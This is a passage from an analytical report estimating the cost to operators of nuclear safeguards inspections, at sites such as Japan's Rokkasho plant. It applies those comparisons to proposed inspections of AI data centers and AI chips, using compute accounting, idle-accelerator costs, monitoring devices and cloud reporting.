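About once a year, the operator takes a physical inventory of all its nuclear material, and the IAEA then verifies it. At a reactor, inspectors mostly count the fuel assemblies by reading their serial numbers, and they test some with instruments. They generally do this while the reactor is shut down. A reactor has to stop for refueling anyway, so the inspection need not reduce output.

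A delay would be expensive, however. At the £50 per megawatt-hour assumed earlier, a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns £50,000 an hour. If the inspection kept it closed for six extra hours, the operator would lose £300,000 in sales.

Inspections are harder to fit around production at fuel plants. These plants receive uranium as powder or as uranium hexafluoride in cylinders, turn it into pellets, and load the pellets into rods. Some of the uranium sticks to the equipment. This "hold-up" is hard to measure, so staff may clean out the equipment before the inventory. A plant may also have to limit its work because containers moving near the inspectors' instruments disturb the radiation readings.

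Published accounts of these stoppages do not always include their length in days, so the cost has to be estimated from assumptions. Suppose a plant makes 600 metric tons of fuel a year over 300 working days, or 2 tons a day. It charges $300 per kilogram for fabrication, and its customers supply the uranium. A day's production then earns $600,000 in fabrication fees. If the plant saves 30% of that on materials and energy when it stops, the net loss is $420,000 a day. The table shows the cost of a five-day inventory in three situations.

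| Situation | Days of output lost | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The plant would otherwise have run throughout | 5 | $2.1 million |
| Three of the days replace cleaning or maintenance it needed anyway | 2 | $840,000 |
| Spare capacity lets it make up all the output later | 0 | Mainly staff time |

In the last case, 40 employees working eight hours a day would cost about $109,000. The first figure already includes their wages, because the plant still pays them while it has nothing to sell.

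The middle row is probably the most realistic for many plants. Operators that make fuel of several enrichments often clean out their equipment between batches, since mixed material is costly to deal with. They also need an inventory for their own accounts. As with record-keeping, only the expense the treaty adds counts as a safeguards cost, and a manager who can choose the inventory date can keep it small.

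Nuclear material is harder to measure at reprocessing plants. They dissolve spent fuel in acid and separate out the plutonium and uranium, so at any moment much of the material is flowing through tanks, columns and pipes. The most accurate way to measure it is a "flushout", in which staff drain the process. Cipiti's *Advanced Reprocessing Plant Monitoring Systems*, a Sandia National Laboratories paper, notes that flushouts cost the operator money because they require a shutdown. A flushout can also come months after a theft.

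Operators were looking for an alternative decades ago. Ellis, Ehinger and Plummer, three employees of the company behind the Barnwell plant in South Carolina, wrote in *In-Process Inventory Estimation in a Reprocessing Facility for Near-Real-Time Accounting* (1981) that the cost and downtime of inventories had limited how often a plant could balance its material accounts. They developed a way to estimate the material in the process instead. Cipiti thought such "near-real-time accounting" might eventually make flushouts unnecessary, which would give operators a reason to want it. So far it has mostly added checks between flushouts.

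### Japan's Rokkasho plant

Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited (JNFL) built the Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant in northern Japan to process 800 metric tons of spent fuel a year. The plant is many years late. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* (2026), JNFL plans to process its first 70 tons in the second half of fiscal 2027 and to reach 400 tons a year in fiscal 2030.

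Those 400 tons would yield 3.2 tons of plutonium, so the full 800 tons would yield about 6.4. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb. If the plant's measurements were off by 1%, the error over a year would be 64 kg, or roughly enough for eight bombs. Accounting alone could not show that nothing was missing, so the IAEA decided to also monitor the process from end to end.

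The result is more than 50 measuring or monitoring systems and about 70 cameras, according to *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009). The spent-fuel area alone has 12 cameras above the storage ponds, six underwater cameras, and eight neutron and eight gamma detectors. Further along, cameras combined with radiation detectors follow each fuel assembly to the machine that cuts it up. Other instruments check for plutonium in the waste, including the empty metal tubes left after the fuel dissolves.

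This is partly because Rokkasho is remote and far from the IAEA's headquarters in Vienna. The Agency therefore relied more on unattended equipment than it might have at a plant inspectors could reach easily.

Johnson and Ehinger write in *Designing and Operating for Safeguards* (2010) that the cost was more than the IAEA could afford, so the Japanese government and JNFL had to share it. They give no total or percentages. In their 2009 report, they wrote that the operator, the state and the IAEA need to share in providing the money and staff, "with the operator carrying the largest burden". They were writing for the US Energy Department, not for JNFL, and had no obvious reason to exaggerate the operator's part. The table shows who contributed what.

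| Contribution | Main contributor |
|---|---|
| Expert forum on how to safeguard large plants, 1988–1992 | Largely the Japanese government |
| Scale models of process equipment, for working out how much material it holds | JNFL |
| Changes to a tank that the IAEA found unsuitable | JNFL |
| A specialist to work with the IAEA's team in Vienna | JNFL |
| Development and supply of many safeguards systems | IAEA member states' support programs |
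| On-site laboratory | Operated jointly by the IAEA and Japan |

The plant makes its first accurate measurement of the dissolved fuel in the tank. The Japanese side had built and tested an exact copy, but tests before startup showed that air bubbles were collecting under metal sheaths inside the real tank and distorting the pressure readings. The IAEA asked for a change, and the operator had to cut the sheaths away "at great cost and time". Under the standard safeguards agreement, an operator could hope to recover such a cost only if the IAEA had agreed beforehand to pay it.

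Calibration was also slow and resource-intensive, according to Ehinger and Johnson. The IAEA decided that nearly 100 of the plant's hundreds of vessels mattered for safeguards. For the most important ones, inspectors watched three complete calibrations, in which staff added measured amounts of liquid and recorded the readings. The operator had to calibrate these vessels anyway, so the only extra cost came from the repetitions and the waiting.

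Sharing instruments also added expense. The expert forum had recommended that the IAEA, the government and sometimes the operator save money by sharing instruments, which would need less space and hardware. But the IAEA cannot rely on readings from a device that the inspected company or its government could tamper with unless it has proof that the data are genuine. Most of the shared systems had few or no features to provide that proof, and adding them later raised the total cost significantly. Ehinger and Johnson concluded that it might have been cheaper for the IAEA to own and control the equipment, although lack of space would always make some sharing necessary.

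Japan's Nuclear Material Control Center (NMCC) lists measuring devices, cameras and seals among the equipment it uses jointly with the IAEA, and the IAEA's design guidance still counts shared equipment as a possible benefit. Rokkasho shows, however, that if equipment is to be shared, the designers have to build in protection against tampering from the beginning.

Some of the investment also saves the operator work. According to Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority, the IAEA and Japan have jointly run the on-site laboratory since 2005. Without it, JNFL would have to prepare more radioactive samples for shipment to the IAEA's laboratory near Vienna, fill in more shipping papers and take more responsibility for accidents. But building and running such a laboratory can be expensive, and this one will have been open for more than 20 years by the plant's planned commercial start.

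Safeguards do not seem to be a major reason for Rokkasho's rising cost. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Rokkasho costs rise again* (2025), when the estimate rose again in 2025, the government-backed body that oversees reprocessing attributed the increase to new regulatory standards, maintenance during the delay, additional work on compliance and stable operation, and economic conditions. The additional compliance and operation work could include some safeguards work, but safeguards are not listed as a cause.

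JNFL may not ultimately bear its share of these costs. According to *Rokkasho Redux*, an analysis from APLN, a network of Asia-Pacific policy specialists, electric utilities pay a yearly reprocessing fee based on the spent fuel they produce, whether or not the plant operates. The utilities' customers therefore cover the cost of delays, and would presumably also cover the cost of safeguards and stoppages.

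A yearly flushout may also have little effect on Rokkasho's output at first. Suppose the plant can process its 800 tons in 200 working days, or 4 tons a day. The 400 tons planned for fiscal 2030 would then take 100 days, leaving plenty of time for a two-week flushout. At full capacity, if the schedule had no spare time, the flushout would leave 56 tons of fuel unprocessed, or 7% of the year's output.

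To reduce the need for stoppages, the plant also balances its nuclear material accounts every month while it is running. The sampling system cannot take enough samples at once to check the whole inventory, so inspectors take smaller sets about every ten days. The operator must be able to state its inventory almost immediately at any time. The operator avoids more frequent shutdowns this way, but needs better instruments and accounting software, and staff ready to answer questions about the figures.

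### Equipment instead of visits

Rokkasho's equipment also replaces some human inspection. At Tokai, Japan's previous, smaller reprocessing plant, the IAEA kept one inspector on each of three shifts whenever the plant was running, and sent more for the monthly checks. Assuming 200 operating days a year, the shifts alone required 600 inspector-days annually. If one employee accompanied each inspector for eight hours, halving those inspector-days would save the operator about $163,000 a year.

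Whether that pays for the equipment depends on how many visits a site would otherwise receive. The table compares two imaginary sites, a reactor and a large plant, using assumed installation and upkeep costs. At the reactor, remote monitoring replaces three one-day visits a year, each of which would have occupied three employees. At the large plant, it replaces 300 of 600 inspector-days.

| | Reactor | Large processing plant |
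|---|---|---|
| Operator's cost of installation | $50,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Staff time saved each year | $4,900 | $163,000 |
| Upkeep each year | $2,200 | $50,000 |
| Time to recover the cost | About 18 years | About 9 years |

Neither investment looks attractive if it only saves staff time. Both would look much better if the equipment also prevented stoppages, because one day of output at the fuel plant described earlier is worth more than the large plant in the table would save on escorts in two years.

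The IAEA has stronger reasons than operators to prefer equipment, because each visit requires travel and a scarce specialist's time. It also says remote data reduce the time inspectors spend on site and so disturb the plant less. Both sides can benefit, but not equally, so an operator asked to pay for installation may reasonably ask how many visits the equipment will replace.

Random inspections at short notice can also reduce visits, because inspectors check only a few of the deliveries to a fuel plant rather than every one. The operator reports receipts and shipments to the authorities, normally on the day they happen, so that it cannot adjust its records after learning which delivery the inspectors will check. If these reports take 15 minutes on each of 300 working days, they cost about $5,100 a year.

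The plant may also have to hold new material for an agreed period before using it, so that inspectors have a chance to check it. This could cost more than the reports. At 2 tons a day, a five-day wait keeps 10 tons of uranium in storage. If the uranium is worth $2,000 a kilogram, the stock is worth $20 million, and financing it at 5% a year costs $1 million annually. That is an upper limit, because most plants would keep some material in reserve anyway, and the customer may own it. Still, a few extra days of waiting could cost the operator more than it saves on escorts.

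The clearest list of savings is in *Efficiency of IAEA Safeguards Implementation and Innovation* (Cooley, Khlebnikov and colleagues, 2022), written by American and Russian specialists, including Shea, for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on reducing nuclear dangers. The paper reports that ending routine quarterly inspections at light-water reactors, the most common type, saved several hundred inspection days in countries where the IAEA had found no sign of undeclared nuclear material or activities. One operator also coordinated work at three facilities so that a single team of inspectors could cover all of them.

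Other savings went mainly to the IAEA. Basing inspectors in Toronto and Tokyo instead of Vienna doubled the days they could spend inspecting and cut travel costs. Operators gain little from this because they still receive the same inspections.

Cooley and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had systematically documented, analyzed or reported these savings. Operators may have saved little. If "several hundred" means 300 days and each day took eight hours of one employee's time, the reactors saved about $163,000 in total.

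The group also tried to measure efficiency from the IAEA's budget. Between 2010 and 2019, the Agency's regular spending on safeguards rose by 30%, from €110.2 million to €142.9 million, while the amount of nuclear material under safeguards rose by 26%. Spending per unit of material rose by about 3%, less than inflation. This suggests the IAEA became somewhat more efficient, but it doesn't show whether operators did, because an agency can cut its own costs by getting plants to install more equipment and file more reports.

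### Designing for safeguards from the start

In what the IAEA calls "safeguards by design", designers consider where cameras, seals and instruments will go while they can still move walls and cables on a drawing. The practice is voluntary, but countries with comprehensive safeguards agreements must now send the IAEA preliminary design information as soon as they decide to build a nuclear facility. In the 1970s they could wait until six months before the plant opened, when it was already built.

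Under the old approach at Tokai, the IAEA had little or no influence on the original design, and its early attempts to add equipment were unusable or inadequate. In 1987 it began an improvement plan that identified 28 needs and lasted about ten years. Officials decided against adding an automatic sampling system because it would have been too intrusive and expensive. Ehinger and Johnson call laying new data lines in a finished plant "nearly impossible".

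Belgium's nuclear regulator, FANC (2022), also warned in a white paper that without early planning, adding cameras or seals usually requires expensive changes to a finished plant. Designers have little reason to plan for safeguards unless required to, because the company that builds the plant pays for an extra cable route, while the later savings may go to the operator or the IAEA.

The evidence that early planning is cheaper is convincing, but it is weak on how much cheaper. It comes mostly from safeguards specialists, who want designers to consult them. The IAEA's guidance includes a chart in which the cost of correcting a design rises by orders of magnitude as a project advances, but the chart is a hypothetical example from general engineering. Rokkasho and Tokai are real cases, but the evidence from them doesn't include prices.

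The IAEA's figure of 0.1% of capital cost is a rough guide at best, since it is the low end of what the Agency considers possible. It also rises with the cost of the rest of the plant, even if the price of equipment such as cameras stays the same. *Safeguarding a Nuclear Energy "Boom"* (Findlay, 2025) reports that the two new reactors at Vogtle in Georgia cost $35 billion, including financing, which was $17 billion over budget. Applying 0.1% gives $35 million on the final cost but $18 million on the original budget.

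An operator that contacts the IAEA early may still learn its requirements too late to meet them easily. JNFL gave the IAEA preliminary designs very early, but the Agency could not yet say exactly what it needed. By the time it could, JNFL's contracts made changes difficult. The IAEA also started work on its data-collection software too late, so JNFL had to change the format of its reports and how it sent them, which added cost. Designers can partly avoid late equipment changes by providing spare space, power and cable routes before they know which devices will use them.

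Shea proposed including safeguards in the price of new facilities. The vendor of an exported plant would work out the equipment with the IAEA. The buyer would then know the cost in advance, and the vendor would have a reason to design the equipment well. But Shea also wanted abnormal safeguards readings to prevent the plant from running, as safety systems can. A false alarm that closed the 1,000-megawatt reactor for a day would cost £1.2 million in sales. Ehinger and Johnson, by contrast, recommend keeping inspectors' data systems physically separate from the plant's controls so that the data systems cannot interfere with production.

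These choices would matter more for small modular reactors, because a company hopes to build many copies of one design. It could spread the cost of planning across the copies, but a mistake in the first design could require the same repair at every site. Findlay notes that some small modular reactors are smaller versions of today's light-water reactors and might be easier to safeguard. Others use new fuels or designs that may need new ways of monitoring and accounting.

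Each small reactor would also spread the cost of its equipment over less output. Suppose a 1,000-megawatt reactor costs $8 billion to build and its safeguards cost 0.1% of that, which is $8 million, or $8 per kilowatt of capacity. If a 300-megawatt reactor needs three-quarters as much equipment, its safeguards cost $6 million, or $20 per kilowatt. That is two and a half times as much per kilowatt, but still only 0.25% of the construction cost if the small reactor costs the same per kilowatt to build.

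Developers have begun to address safeguards before building, but they seem to have published little about what this will cost them. GE Vernova, which is developing a small reactor, has prepared a safeguards document for Britain. A World Nuclear News *Viewpoint* article describes safeguards by design as a central focus of an IAEA symposium, which was to include a training day for engineers, designers and project managers. Industry has a commercial reason to take part, because a reactor that is easy to inspect should be easier to sell in countries that must accept inspections.

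Governments will also have to spend time on safeguards by design. Whitlock (2024) points out that it can take significant state resources at first, even if it avoids later burdens. A country buying its first reactor may not have the staff to advise a designer, and the designer may be working under another government's authority. The future operator then has the most to gain from asking early where the cameras will go, since it will have to work around them for decades.

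## What would inspections cost data-center operators?

As of early December 2026, no treaty lets international inspectors into AI data centers, so any cost estimate has to be based on proposals, comparisons and arithmetic. Stopping 100,000 accelerators for a day would cost roughly $6.6 million to $15.9 million at recent rental prices, depending on the chip. Pausing 1% of them for a day would cost roughly $66,000 to $159,000 if the rest kept working, which is still several times the $10,000 or so that a chemical plant spends on an inspection. Paperwork and escorts would cost a large operator little compared with idle chips, but a monitoring device that slowed the whole site by 0.1% could cost millions of dollars a year.

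Recent agreements fall well short of an inspection treaty. In November 2026 the United States and eight partners agreed to identify and protect AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026). An inspection treaty would probably need China as a member, and Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) suggests that the two countries were moving apart. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that American AI companies agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. The companies would presumably pay these auditors, whereas a chemical plant pays no fee for a CWC inspection.

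### What the proposals would require

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of the more detailed proposals for checking compliance with an AI agreement. The table shows how many of the eight include each duty that would fall on a data center, along with the closest chemical or nuclear precedent.

| Duty | Proposals, out of 8 | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Registering where accelerators are | 7 | Chemical declarations, or nuclear inventory reports if chips move often |
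| Admitting on-site inspectors | 7 | Chemical inspections if visits are rare, nuclear if they are constant |
| Accepting challenge inspections | 6 | CWC challenge inspections |
| Hosting tamper-proof cameras | 5 | IAEA cameras |
| Reporting how the chips are used | 5 | Nuclear material accountancy |
| Attaching external monitoring devices | 4 | IAEA radiation monitors |
| Letting inspectors re-run past work | 3 | Duplicate samples of nuclear material |

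Usage reports would work much like a nuclear plant's accounts. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes "compute accounting", in which a data center keeps a registry of what its chips did. Inspectors check that the registry is accurate, then add up the chip-hours to see whether enough remain for a forbidden training run.

A site with 100,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia accelerator, has 72 million accelerator-hours available in a 30-day month. If the logs cover 99% of them, 720,000 hours are unaccounted for. An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so the missing hours could hide a run of about 10²⁴ operations. Inspectors enforcing a limit of 10²⁶ operations could accept that gap for years. If the limit were 10²⁴, they could not accept it for even one month, so the operator would have to keep far more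 exact records.

Inspectors could test the logs by re-running a sample of the declared work and comparing the results. They could also check the logs against physical evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes network taps, which intercept the data that chips exchange, and sensors that record measurements such as power use. The paper's proposals cover projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so they would not apply to most users of AI chips.

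Baker and colleagues write that many of these tools still have to be built or stress-tested. Ordinary visits need no new technology, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes them as deployable now, though labor-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. Koopmanschap and Barten analyze technical feasibility but not commercial obstacles. The cost figures below are therefore illustrations based on market prices and stated assumptions.

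### Paperwork: an American proposal from 2024

The most useful official estimate of paperwork comes from BIS, the agency that also collects chemical declarations. In September 2024 it proposed reporting rules for large AI training runs and computing clusters (Federal Register, 2024). A company would have had to report if it planned a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations within six months. It would also have had to report obtaining or developing a cluster with fast internal links and a peak speed above 10²⁰ operations a second, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s at the precision commonly used for training.

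Reporting would have started with a quarterly email. BIS would then have sent questions about the company's training plans, its security, who held the model weights, and the results of safety tests. The company would have had 30 days to answer, 14 days to fix an incomplete answer, and seven days to clarify anything still unclear.

BIS estimated that all this would take 5,000 hours a year across the industry and expected the rules to cover between zero and 15 companies. With 15 companies, the average is 333 hours each, or about $22,600 at the $67.82 an hour used earlier. Those 333 hours are about 63 times the official estimate for a UDOC declaration but less than half of the 792 hours that the NRC estimates for a nuclear operator. If only five companies had qualified, the average would have been 1,000 hours. BIS did not break the hours down by task, so it is hard to tell which average is more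 realistic.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, wrote in its *Comments to BIS on Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models* (2024) that the estimate of 333 hours "vastly underestimates" the work, but it gave no figure of its own. It asked BIS to require reports once or twice a year instead of every quarter, and to allow 60 days to answer questions.

The hours matter little at this scale, though the association may well be right about them. If the work took ten times as long, and the engineers and lawyers doing it cost $300 an hour, the annual bill would be $1 million. A site with 100,000 of Nvidia's newer B200 accelerators would lose about that much in an hour and a half of idling. The bill would be a much greater burden for a small company, but BIS expected to regulate only well-resourced technology companies.

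BIS had already answered some of the objections in its notice. It argued that quarterly reports would give the government timely information and that a regular schedule would help companies plan. It also said that a company with nothing new to report could send a simple notification. The association wanted this option for clusters that merely stayed in operation, but the draft regulation provided a short form only for companies with no reportable activities.

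The association also worried about leaks. BIS planned to collect the first notifications by ordinary email, and the association asked for a more secure method and an explicit exemption from the Freedom of Information Act. BIS had promised to treat the answers as confidential under the Defense Production Act, which bars publication unless the President decides that secrecy would harm national defense. Chemical firms already have a freedom-of-information exemption, and giving AI companies the same protection would burden the government very little.

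The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, objected to using computing power to decide who must report. ITIF's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024) argued that computing power is a poor measure of risk, because a model trained with less of it may be more dangerous, and preferred thresholds based on performance. Those might target the risk better, but a company can calculate the size of a training run before it starts and can measure the model's performance only afterward. A threshold based on computing power also lets nearly every company see immediately that it is exempt.

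The dispute was never settled. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal in January 2025, and BIS does not appear to have issued a final rule. The forecast therefore can't be compared with reported hours, although the one for chemical inspections eventually could be.

### What idle accelerators cost

The cost of an interruption is easier to estimate for a data center than for a chemical plant, because accelerators have a public rental market. In mid-October 2026, H100s rented for $2.74 an hour in completed deals, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). B200s were more expensive, at $6.62 an hour on one index and $8.92 on another in early December, according to Сизов's *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (2026).

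The cost of a stoppage is the number of accelerators stopped, times the hours they are idle, times the hourly price of each. The table uses the lower price for each chip and compares the B200 result with a $10,000 chemical inspection.

| What stops at a site with 100,000 accelerators | Accelerator-hours lost | H100 at $2.74 | B200 at $6.62 | B200 cost in chemical inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
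| Everything, for 24 hours | 2,400,000 | $6.6 million | $15.9 million | 1,600 |
| Everything, for one hour | 100,000 | $274,000 | $662,000 | 66 |
| 1% of the site, for 24 hours | 24,000 | $66,000 | $159,000 | 16 |
| 1% of the site, for one hour | 1,000 | $2,740 | $6,620 | 0.7 |

The estimate also depends on the index used. The full day's stoppage would cost $21.4 million at $8.92 an hour and $22.8 million at $9.52, the late-November figure in EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

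A data center saves very little by stopping, unlike the chemical plant in the earlier example, which avoided costs equal to 60% of its lost revenue. An H100 site needs roughly one kilowatt per chip, so at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, a day's stoppage at the 100,000-chip site would save about $192,000 in electricity, or 3% of the loss.

Operators may also find it difficult to make up the lost time afterward. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* page lists some H100 rentals as sold out from February to April 2026. In such a market, an operator has no spare machines to use for catching up and may be unable to rent replacements.

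Rental prices are an imperfect guide to what the operator loses. A cloud company with fixed contracts might keep collecting rent while its customers bore the loss, unless the contracts entitled them to refunds. A company that sells access to its own models loses sales of "tokens", the units of text it bills for. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that token prices and accelerator rents moved in opposite directions during 2026, so the loss in sales could differ widely from the rental value. For a company training a new model, the stoppage delays the work by a day, which could matter a great deal in a close race or hardly at all.

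A monitoring failure is more likely to shut down a whole site than an inspection, since inspectors would have little reason to stop all work just to look around. In the control system that Koopmanschap and Barten consider sufficient, the operator powers off hardware whenever inspectors cannot be sure what it is doing, and closes the whole facility as a last resort. The lost computing is a cost of the ban if the treaty forbids the work, but a cost of verification if the work is permitted and stops only because a camera broke. The treaty should set a deadline for repairing the camera and specify who pays for the lost computing until then.

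### Which 1%?

Pausing 1% of a site costs little only if the other 99% can keep running. In a large training run, the accelerators repeatedly exchange results and wait for one another, so removing 1,000 of them without preparation could stall the whole run. A day's pause would then cost $15.9 million instead of $159,000.

Hardware fails often at large sites, so operators keep spare machines and regularly save the state of a run, which lets them restart it from a recent point. If they save every hour and inspectors stop the run without warning, they lose half an hour of work on average, worth $331,000 at the B200 price. A few minutes' notice would let staff save first and avoid most of that loss. It could also let a cheating operator replace a forbidden workload with a permitted one, so inspectors might want the records locked before they give notice.

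The number of machines inspectors need to check depends more on the fraction that might be in violation than on the size of the site. Suppose the 100,000 accelerators sit eight to a server and 1% of the 12,500 servers do not match the declaration. A random sample of 300 servers has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If opening a server takes 20 minutes of one employee's time and puts it out of service for an hour, checking the sample would take 100 hours of staff time and 300 server-hours of downtime.

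| Check | Staff time | Lost computing, B200 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 random servers | $6,800 | $15,900 | $22,700 |
| All 12,500 servers | $283,000 | $662,000 | $945,000 |

Not counting briefings and escorts, the sample costs about twice as much as a chemical inspection, and a complete count costs more than 90 times as much. Reading labels without opening the servers would avoid nearly all the lost computing, but inspectors would have to trust that the right chips were inside. The sample works only if inspectors choose the servers, because an operator allowed to offer its spare machines could cut the cost to almost nothing and make the check worthless.

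A remote check might save staff time too. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates video tours, in which an auditor tells an employee where to point the camera, as less invasive than a visit. The employee still has to walk the site, but the operator does not need to brief and escort a foreign team.

### Devices that never leave

Monitoring equipment that runs all year could cost operators far more than inspection visits. A site with 100,000 accelerators has 876 million accelerator-hours in a year. If monitoring slowed its work by 1%, the operator would lose $58 million at the B200 price, the same as if the site closed for more than three and a half days. A 0.1% slowdown would cost $5.8 million, about the same as 36 inspections that each paused 1% of the site for a day.

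A verification device could slow a data center's work, depending on its design. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) sketches a gateway that uses network taps to capture a cluster's traffic for later checking. A tap that only copies the data need not delay it, but one that handles each message before passing it on could, and a fault in it could interrupt the whole cluster. Operators would therefore have good reason to ask for a trial under full load before accepting any device.

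As at nuclear plants, adding equipment late would cost more than planning for it. Baker and colleagues think that taps and sensors could be added to existing chips, though the strongest taps would need redesigned hardware next to the chip. If each of the 12,500 servers needed a $500 device and an hour out of service, the devices would cost $6.25 million and the lost time would cost $662,000. An operator that installed the devices before opening or during maintenance would avoid most of the cost of lost time.

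Four of the eight proposals also include kill switches. A false alarm that turned off the B200 site would cost $662,000 an hour. Baker and colleagues urge caution about verification tools that can also enforce the rules, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. This would reduce the risk of a mistaken shutdown but might delay a justified one.

Re-running 1% of the site's past work would take about 1,000 accelerators running all year, worth another $58 million. That is more than half of the OPCW's annual budget, for one data center. Under the IAEA's standard agreement, the Agency pays for extra measurements its inspectors request. If an AI treaty copied that clause, the treaty body would need far smaller samples or a far larger budget.

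Smaller samples can still be useful. Repeating twenty random ten-minute segments a year would take about 333,000 accelerator-hours, worth $2.2 million. The segments would have an 88% chance of including some false work if a tenth of the site's declared work were false, and an 18% chance if 1% were.

The operator would also have to store enough information for someone to repeat the work. If a full saved copy of a training run takes up 14 terabytes and storage costs $20 per terabyte a month, keeping hourly copies from a 90-day run would cost about $600,000 a month, and keeping daily copies about $25,000. But with daily copies, inspectors would have to repeat a full day's work, worth $15.9 million, to get from one copy to the next, instead of an hour's work, worth $662,000. If the operator paid for storage and the treaty body paid for the re-runs, the operator would prefer daily copies and the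 treaty body would prefer hourly ones.

Keeping one inspector on site around the clock would be cheap by comparison. If one employee always accompanied the inspector, the escorts would cost about $594,000 a year. That is high by the standards of a chemical plant, but less than the B200 site would lose in one idle hour.

### Weights, code and customers' data

Theft is a more serious risk for an AI developer than for most chemical firms. An inspector who sees a reactor learns part of a process, and a competitor would still have to build a plant to use it. Someone who copies a model's weights has the finished product, and the weights of a trillion-parameter model can fit on a pocket-sized drive.

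An inspector cannot read a model's weights by looking at a server. For a hardware count, the host team could ban electronic devices, turn off screens and let only facility staff touch the machines. This kind of managed access is as cheap as covering pipe labels. But a rival could still use the number of chips, the layout and the power supply to estimate how large a model the company can train.

Monitoring devices and re-runs are harder to make safe because they handle the data itself. The operator may also suspect that the equipment steals secrets, and the inspectors may suspect that the operator has altered it. Baker and colleagues propose devices that both sides have vetted, and small "trusted clusters" that both can physically secure. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". The shared instruments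 at Rokkasho posed a simpler version of this problem.

Suppose a theft of weights would cost a developer $500 million. If monitoring added a 1-in-10,000 chance of theft each year, the expected loss would be $50,000 a year, much less than the cost of the devices. At 1 in 100, it would be $5 million, close to the cost of a 0.1% slowdown. Nobody has measured this chance, because the equipment does not yet exist. An operator can therefore reasonably demand that outsiders try to break into the equipment before accepting it, and Baker and colleagues list such testing as work still to be done.

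Rules about research methods would expose even more. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) discusses having developers submit all the code for a training run so that inspectors can check it for new methods. Developers would also log their training data, which inspectors could scan for text written by AI. A program could do that scan inside the data center and report only whether the data passed. But deciding whether code contains an important new method probably takes an expert, who would also recognize an idea worth stealing. Specialty chemical firms had the same fear about inspectors in 1997.

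Inspections could expose the data of customers who never agreed to them. A data center may process medical records, legal documents or private conversations, and the operator usually has legal and contractual duties to protect them. Inspectors checking for forbidden training rarely need to read any of this. A log showing that a group of chips answered customers' questions, along with a physical measurement consistent with the log, might be enough. Re-running a sample of those answers would require the customers' inputs, so a treaty could limit re-runs to training or let customers exclude their data.

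### Clouds where the operator does not control the work

Unlike a chemical company, which knows what it makes, a cloud provider rents its machines to other companies and often cannot see what they run. Some customers encrypt their work to keep the provider from seeing it. The provider can declare how many accelerators it has, who rented them and for how long. If it also had to declare what each customer did, it would have to either inspect its customers or repeat what they told it.

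Splitting the reporting duty would be simpler. The provider would report the hardware and the rented hours, and large customers would file their own declarations. Two of the eight proposals would also require providers to verify their customers' identities.

The cost would depend largely on how many accelerators a customer can rent before it has to file. Suppose a provider rents 60,000 accelerators to three AI developers and 40,000 to 4,000 small customers, averaging ten each. With a threshold of 1,000 accelerators, only the three developers would have to file. At the 333 hours a year implied by the 2024 American proposal, filing would cost about $68,000 in total. If all 4,003 customers had to file and each spent as long, it would cost $90 million. A form for small customers would surely be shorter, but even at five hours each, the length of a typical UDOC declaration, the total would be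 about $1.4 million.

A high threshold lets a cheater split one large project among many small accounts, just as a chemical site could keep each of its plants just below the limit for PFIB. Providers could look for accounts that share an owner, a payment method or a pattern of network traffic. These checks would cost much less than thousands of declarations, but they would require watching customers more closely than some would like.

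If inspectors pause a server that five companies share, all five lose time, even if only one is under suspicion. The provider could first move the other four to spare machines, if it had any. Contracts written before a treaty might not specify whether an inspection excuses the provider from paying refunds, so providers would want national law to settle this before the first inspection.

Operators of large sites could also complain that they would bear the costs of inspection while competitors with hidden sites avoided them. The chemical industry has made a similar complaint. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably find data centers above 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Stricter checks on known sites would not find the hidden ones, so governments would also have to track chips, which would bring chip makers and owners into the verification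 system.

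## What would verification cost chip makers and chip owners?

Counting AI chips would probably be cheap for the companies that make them, because few plants produce them and each chip sells for tens of thousands of dollars. In the examples below, plant inspections, sales records and location checks together typically cost a few dollars per chip. A security feature that slowed each chip by 1% would cost about $340 per chip. These figures are illustrations based on stated assumptions, because there appears to be no published estimate of the full cost to any company involved.

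Chip designers, fabrication plants and chip owners would all pay. Designers such as Nvidia usually don't manufacture their own chips. Fabrication plants, run by companies such as Taiwan's TSMC, make the chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers. The owners are mostly cloud and AI companies.

| Group | One-time cost | Recurring cost | Published estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication plants | Setting up production accounts, preparing for visits | Keeping records, escorting inspectors | None found |
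| Chip designers | Designing and testing security features | Sales records, software updates | Development time and chip area, but no price |
| Chip owners | Configuring networks, adding devices to old chips | Reporting transfers, explaining false alarms, lost performance | None found |

### Fabrication plants

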